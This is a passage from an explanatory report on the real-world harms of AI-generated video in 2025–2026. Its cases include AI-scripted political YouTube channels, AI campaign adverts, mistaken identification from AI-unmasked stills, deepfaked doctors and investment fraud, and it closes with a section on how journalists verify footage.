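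Newsom's staff privately suspected that a foreign power was involved, but at least one network turned out to be a business. For *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) worked with Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, to trace about a dozen channels on which real people read scripts that seemed to be written with AI. The channels had gathered more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments. Semafor connected them to Caleb Chan, a recent graduate whose companies had advertised for presenters, in one case offering $26 a video. Chan replied that his company was an independent publisher with more than 50 staff, took no money from campaigns, and used no AI newsreaders or bots.

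The presenters' politics could change quickly. One, known as Felmon, hosted a channel that attacked Trump until its views fell and it stopped posting in May. A few weeks later he was on a pro-Trump channel criticising Democrats.

Riddance thought the makers used actors to avoid YouTube's AI labels. If so, the choice made sense, because they filmed a real presenter and examining the footage would not reveal that AI had written the script. Using actors may also have saved money, since ten minutes of generated 720p video would cost about $42 at Google's price.

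According to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*, YouTube removed several channels after Semafor's first report, and most of the channels in the second were unavailable within days. The Next Web noted that YouTube cited its rules on spam and deceptive practices, not the accuracy of the videos, and that both rounds of removals followed press reports. Riddance had been tracking the network for months.

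There is better evidence that people believed the videos in this case than in the case of the war network. Mason Broxham of Riddance thought most of the commenters were real people, unless somebody had built an unusually sophisticated set of fake ones. But there was only about one comment for every 500 views, and people also comment on videos they doubt. The clearest sign that the stories influenced anyone is that the president reposted one.

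### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI openly and on a large scale in the US elections of November 2026. By 11 October they had spent more than $137 million on 220 adverts made at least partly with AI, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The final total was $187 million, and groups affiliated with the Republicans made 90% of the adverts, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites Poynter.

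The October figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group whose staff look for AI disclaimers, follow news reports and flag adverts that appear to contain AI pictures. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes the count as an underestimate, because AI is often hard to spot and no federal rule requires a disclaimer. The count also includes adverts that used AI only for a routine shot, such as a handshake, so it does not show how many adverts were deceptive.

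Many AI-generated election adverts were obvious fantasy. *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising — and divided voters* (Amos, 2026) describes adverts showing Steve Hilton, the Republican candidate for governor of California, as a gladiator and Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman. Others faked an opponent speaking. In the Texas Senate race, an advert for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. The Republican senators' campaign committee released another fake Talarico, reading old social media posts that the real one had written. The words "AI Generated" appeared in tiny letters, according to The American Prospect (2026).

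The second advert is harder to classify than the first. Talarico wrote the posts, but he never performed them for a camera, and the committee chose the tone and expression. Labelling the video as AI-made would be accurate but would not show viewers which parts were true.

More than 70% of the AI adverts that Wesleyan had found by October had no disclaimer. Campaigns have a reason to leave it out. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports research by a foundation linked to the American Association of Political Consultants, in which people were less receptive to an advert's message when they noticed an AI disclaimer.

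None of these figures shows that AI adverts changed votes. Hilton used them and lost, but he was one candidate in a Democratic state, so his loss proves little. A Utah Valley University study found that deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as real media, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. But when the political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck pooled 59 experiments on real campaign adverts in 2020, they found that seeing one changed vote choice by less than a percentage point on average. A fake as persuasive as a real advert could matter in a very close race, but it would not transform most elections. In 2025 the firm AdImpact, whose estimates Wesleyan uses, forecast $10.8 billion of political advertising for these elections, so AI adverts were probably under 2% of the total.

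### A newsroom, a Senate floor and the wrong Steve Grove

Experienced editors have also mistaken AI video for real footage. During the US government shutdown in autumn 2025, when millions of people faced losing food benefits, clips of women threatening to loot shops spread online. Fox News's website quoted several of the women as real people, and publishing the claims under its own name is strong evidence that its editors believed them. After readers pointed out that the clips were AI-generated, Fox rewrote the headline and article and added a note. The clips came with a plausible news story and matched what many people already thought about welfare, so an editor had little reason to check them.

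Senator Durbin displayed an AI-enhanced picture of Alex Pretti's killing in Minneapolis. The killing was real, but the picture got details wrong. Sometimes an official source alters the image itself. The American Prospect reported that in January 2026 a White House account posted an edited photograph of a Black protester in Minnesota that darkened her skin and showed her crying.

Another altered picture from Minneapolis led people to accuse the wrong men. On 7 January 2026 an immigration agent shot and killed Renée Good in her car. Bystanders' videos were genuine, but the agents in them wore masks, so people took stills and used AI tools, including xAI's chatbot Grok, to remove the shooter's mask. The stills did not show the face underneath, so the software invented one. Posts paired that face with the name Steve Grove, although it is unclear where the name came from. The owner of a gun shop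 in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune* both have that name, and both faced accusations online. News organisations later identified the agent as Jonathan Ross.

The people who shared the picture often knew that AI had made it, but they mistakenly believed that the software had recovered something hidden. A label saying "AI" would not have corrected that belief. The harm also did not depend on the number of views, since a few dozen angry people can make life miserable for a shopkeeper.

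### Doctors who never gave the advice

In December 2025 the British fact-checkers Full Fact reported on altered footage of real doctors recommending supplements. David Taylor-Robinson, a professor at the University of Liverpool who works on children's health, discovered 14 doctored videos of himself on TikTok promoting products with unproven benefits. In one he appeared to discuss a supposed menopause symptom called "thermometer leg". The makers had taken genuine footage of him speaking in public and changed what he said.

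A colleague saw the videos and alerted him. TikTok took them down about six weeks after he first complained. The videos directed viewers to a company called Wellness Nest, which told Full Fact it had no connection with them.

Full Fact's investigation established that people saw the videos, but not how many bought the supplements or stopped another treatment because of the videos. Those effects matter most, but they are hard to observe. A woman who spends £30 on useless capsules may never learn that the doctor in the video was fake, and if she delays seeing a real one, her medical records won't show that a TikTok video was the reason.

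YouTube's face-matching tool could find videos like these for a doctor who enrols, but the ones of Taylor-Robinson were on TikTok.

### Investment fraud

Fraud provides the strongest evidence of loss because victims know how much they paid. In March 2025, *The Guardian* and other news organisations described leaked records from scam call centres in Tbilisi, Georgia. According to the records, more than 6,000 people had lost about $35 million in under three years, an average of roughly $5,800 each. Some had responded to adverts with deepfakes of famous people, including one of the British consumer journalist Martin Lewis appearing to recommend an investment.

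The video is only the first step in this kind of fraud. A viewer who clicks the advert leaves a phone number. A caller posing as a financial adviser then asks for a small deposit and shows the victim a website where the money appears to grow. The victim pays in more, and when the victim tries to withdraw the money, the caller invents taxes and fees. It is hard to say how much of the $35 million the deepfakes caused, because the same call centres also used fake news articles and the callers did most of the persuading.

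National figures don't isolate losses to fake video. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of about $21 billion in losses for 2025, of which roughly $893 million, or about 4%, came from complaints that mentioned AI. The AI figure covers cloned voices, false profiles and chatbot-written messages as well as video. It leaves out victims who never noticed the AI or never went to the FBI, and it may include some who wrongly blamed AI, particularly if a caller was simply a good liar.

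A fraudulent video can do a lot of damage even if it convinces almost no one who sees it. If one viewer in 50,000 lost the average amount in the Georgian records, a video seen by a million people would cost 20 of them about $117,000 in total.

### Children

*YouTube strikes down channels after investigation into “bizarre” AI content for kids* (Bennett, 2026) reports that AI-made videos for children are common on some parts of TikTok, and that YouTube banned several channels in February 2026 after a *New York Times* investigation into them. This shows that children could find the videos, but there is hardly any research on how the videos affect them.

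The closest evidence comes from studies of cartoons made by people, not AI. In 2011 the psychologists Angeline Lillard and Jennifer Peterson had 60 four-year-olds each spend nine minutes watching a fast-paced fantasy cartoon, watching a slower educational one, or drawing. Immediately afterwards, the children who watched the fantasy cartoon did worst on tests of self-control and planning. Later experiments by Lillard's team suggested that the cartoon's impossible events affected children more than its speed did.

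AI cartoons are full of impossible events, so the result is a reason to take Fairplay's fears seriously. But Lillard and Peterson measured a short-lived effect after a single viewing, and they used a professionally made cartoon of the kind children have watched for decades. If impossible events are the problem, banning AI cartoons would leave most of them in place. An AI video might be worse than an ordinary cartoon because its story makes no sense or its facts are wrong. Researchers could test that by showing an AI-made counting video to one group of children and a conventional one to a similar group, then asking both groups to count.

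Fairplay claims that slop distorts children's sense of reality and displaces other activities. These claims concern the effects of years of viewing, which are much harder to study, and so far they have only some indirect support. A parent does not need proof of harm to turn off a video that teaches the alphabet in the wrong order, but justifying a platform-wide ban on the grounds that slop harms children's development would take more evidence than anyone has yet produced.

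### How journalists check a video

When software cannot determine whether a video is real, journalists investigate the event it appears to show. They usually start by searching the web for still frames from the video to find the earliest copy. They then ask whoever posted it for the original file, and ask where they were standing and what else they filmed. Someone who was there can normally send footage from before and after the clip, unlike an account that has posted videos of many unrelated disasters that week.

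Fact-checkers also look for the recording a fake may be based on. Reporters at The Texas Tribune (2026) noticed that a woman's clothing and setting in a campaign advert closely resembled those in a newspaper interview she had given four years earlier. The two differed in details such as the shape of her teeth.

To confirm the place, journalists match buildings, road markings, shop signs and hills with satellite pictures and street photographs. To confirm the time, they compare the weather with local records and measure shadows. The sun's height above the horizon is

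angle = arctan(height of an object ÷ length of its shadow)

If a man 1.8 metres tall has a shadow 3.1 metres long on level ground, the sun is about 30° up. Tables of the sun's position give the two times when the sun was at that height on a given day and at a given place, and the direction of the shadow shows whether it was morning or afternoon. A video that someone says they filmed at noon may turn out to be from 4 p.m. or from another season.

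These checks are good at exposing old footage with a false caption, but a generated clip that starts from a real photograph can pass several of them, because the street and the shadows are real. In that case, the most useful check is whether other evidence confirms the event. A strike that destroyed a port would appear in satellite pictures, shipping records and dozens of other people's videos. Making several fakes that agree from every angle would be far harder than making one. After Renée Good's death, *The New York Times* compared bystanders' videos from different angles to work out where the agent had stood when he fired.

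This work takes hours, and a clip can reach its whole audience before anyone finishes. Few viewers can do it themselves, and chatbots are a poor substitute. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, most chatbots resisted election conspiracy theories but could not identify AI-generated pictures, sound or video, even their own.

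### How much harm this adds up to

Sceptics such as Simon and Altay can accept all these cases and still think the alarm excessive. They can fairly object that the most quoted numbers count views, which don't show whether viewers believed what they saw. Nobody knows how many of the war network's 1.8 billion views involved a false story, or how many of those viewers believed it. Incident counts have a similar weakness. The OECD's register classed the fake film trailers that YouTube removed in December 2025 as an actual harm to communities. The trailers disappointed some film fans, which is too minor a harm to count in the same total as a stolen pension.

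Older methods of deception also remain common and effective. The misinformation researcher Claire Wardle told AARP, an organisation for older Americans, that cheap fakes made with ordinary editing software can work as well as deepfakes (*8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI*). A manipulated video that made Nancy Pelosi seem drunk went viral in 2020. Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, concluded that AI did not define the 2024 presidential campaign. The Texas race included invented speech, but PolitiFact also had to check a Paxton advert that left out part of what Talarico really said about the border.

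Several of the cases from 2025 and 2026 support this point. Chan's presenters were real people, and spam channels hired voice actors to read political scripts as early as 2020, according to Calgary Journal (2025). AI mainly made the scripts and pictures cheap enough to produce in bulk. During the trial of the musician Sean Combs, Indicator found 26 YouTube channels using AI slop and false claims to attract viewers. One video had an AI-generated thumbnail of Jay-Z with an invented quotation, but most of its pictures came from television news, so it would be nearly as deceptive without the AI pictures.

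The political channels fit the claim that falsehoods mostly reach people already inclined to believe them. Chan's own tracking page labelled several of his channels "anti-Dem", and Felmon's change of sides suggests that the makers followed their viewers' opinions more than they changed them. On one channel, 80% of viewers were over 55 and 80% were men. But the page did not record viewers' earlier opinions, so it cannot show whether the videos made moderate critics of Newsom more hostile.

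Political inclination matters much less in the other cases. People of any political views may trust a professor's advice about menopause, or click on an investment that Martin Lewis seems to recommend. Fraudsters need only find the few people who will pay, without changing public opinion. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger for elections, where small effects on many people may cancel out, than for fraud, where the losses add up.

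AI video may also erode people's trust in institutions and in real video, a harm that would not show up in any single case. Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans increasingly distrust elite institutions as judges of truth, and that AI makes this worse. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, worries that voters will decide to believe nothing. Laboratory studies give both concerns some support, since people who have just seen AI videos doubt real ones more. But trust in American institutions was falling long before video generators existed. To measure the generators' contribution, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly over several years and record what they had been watching.
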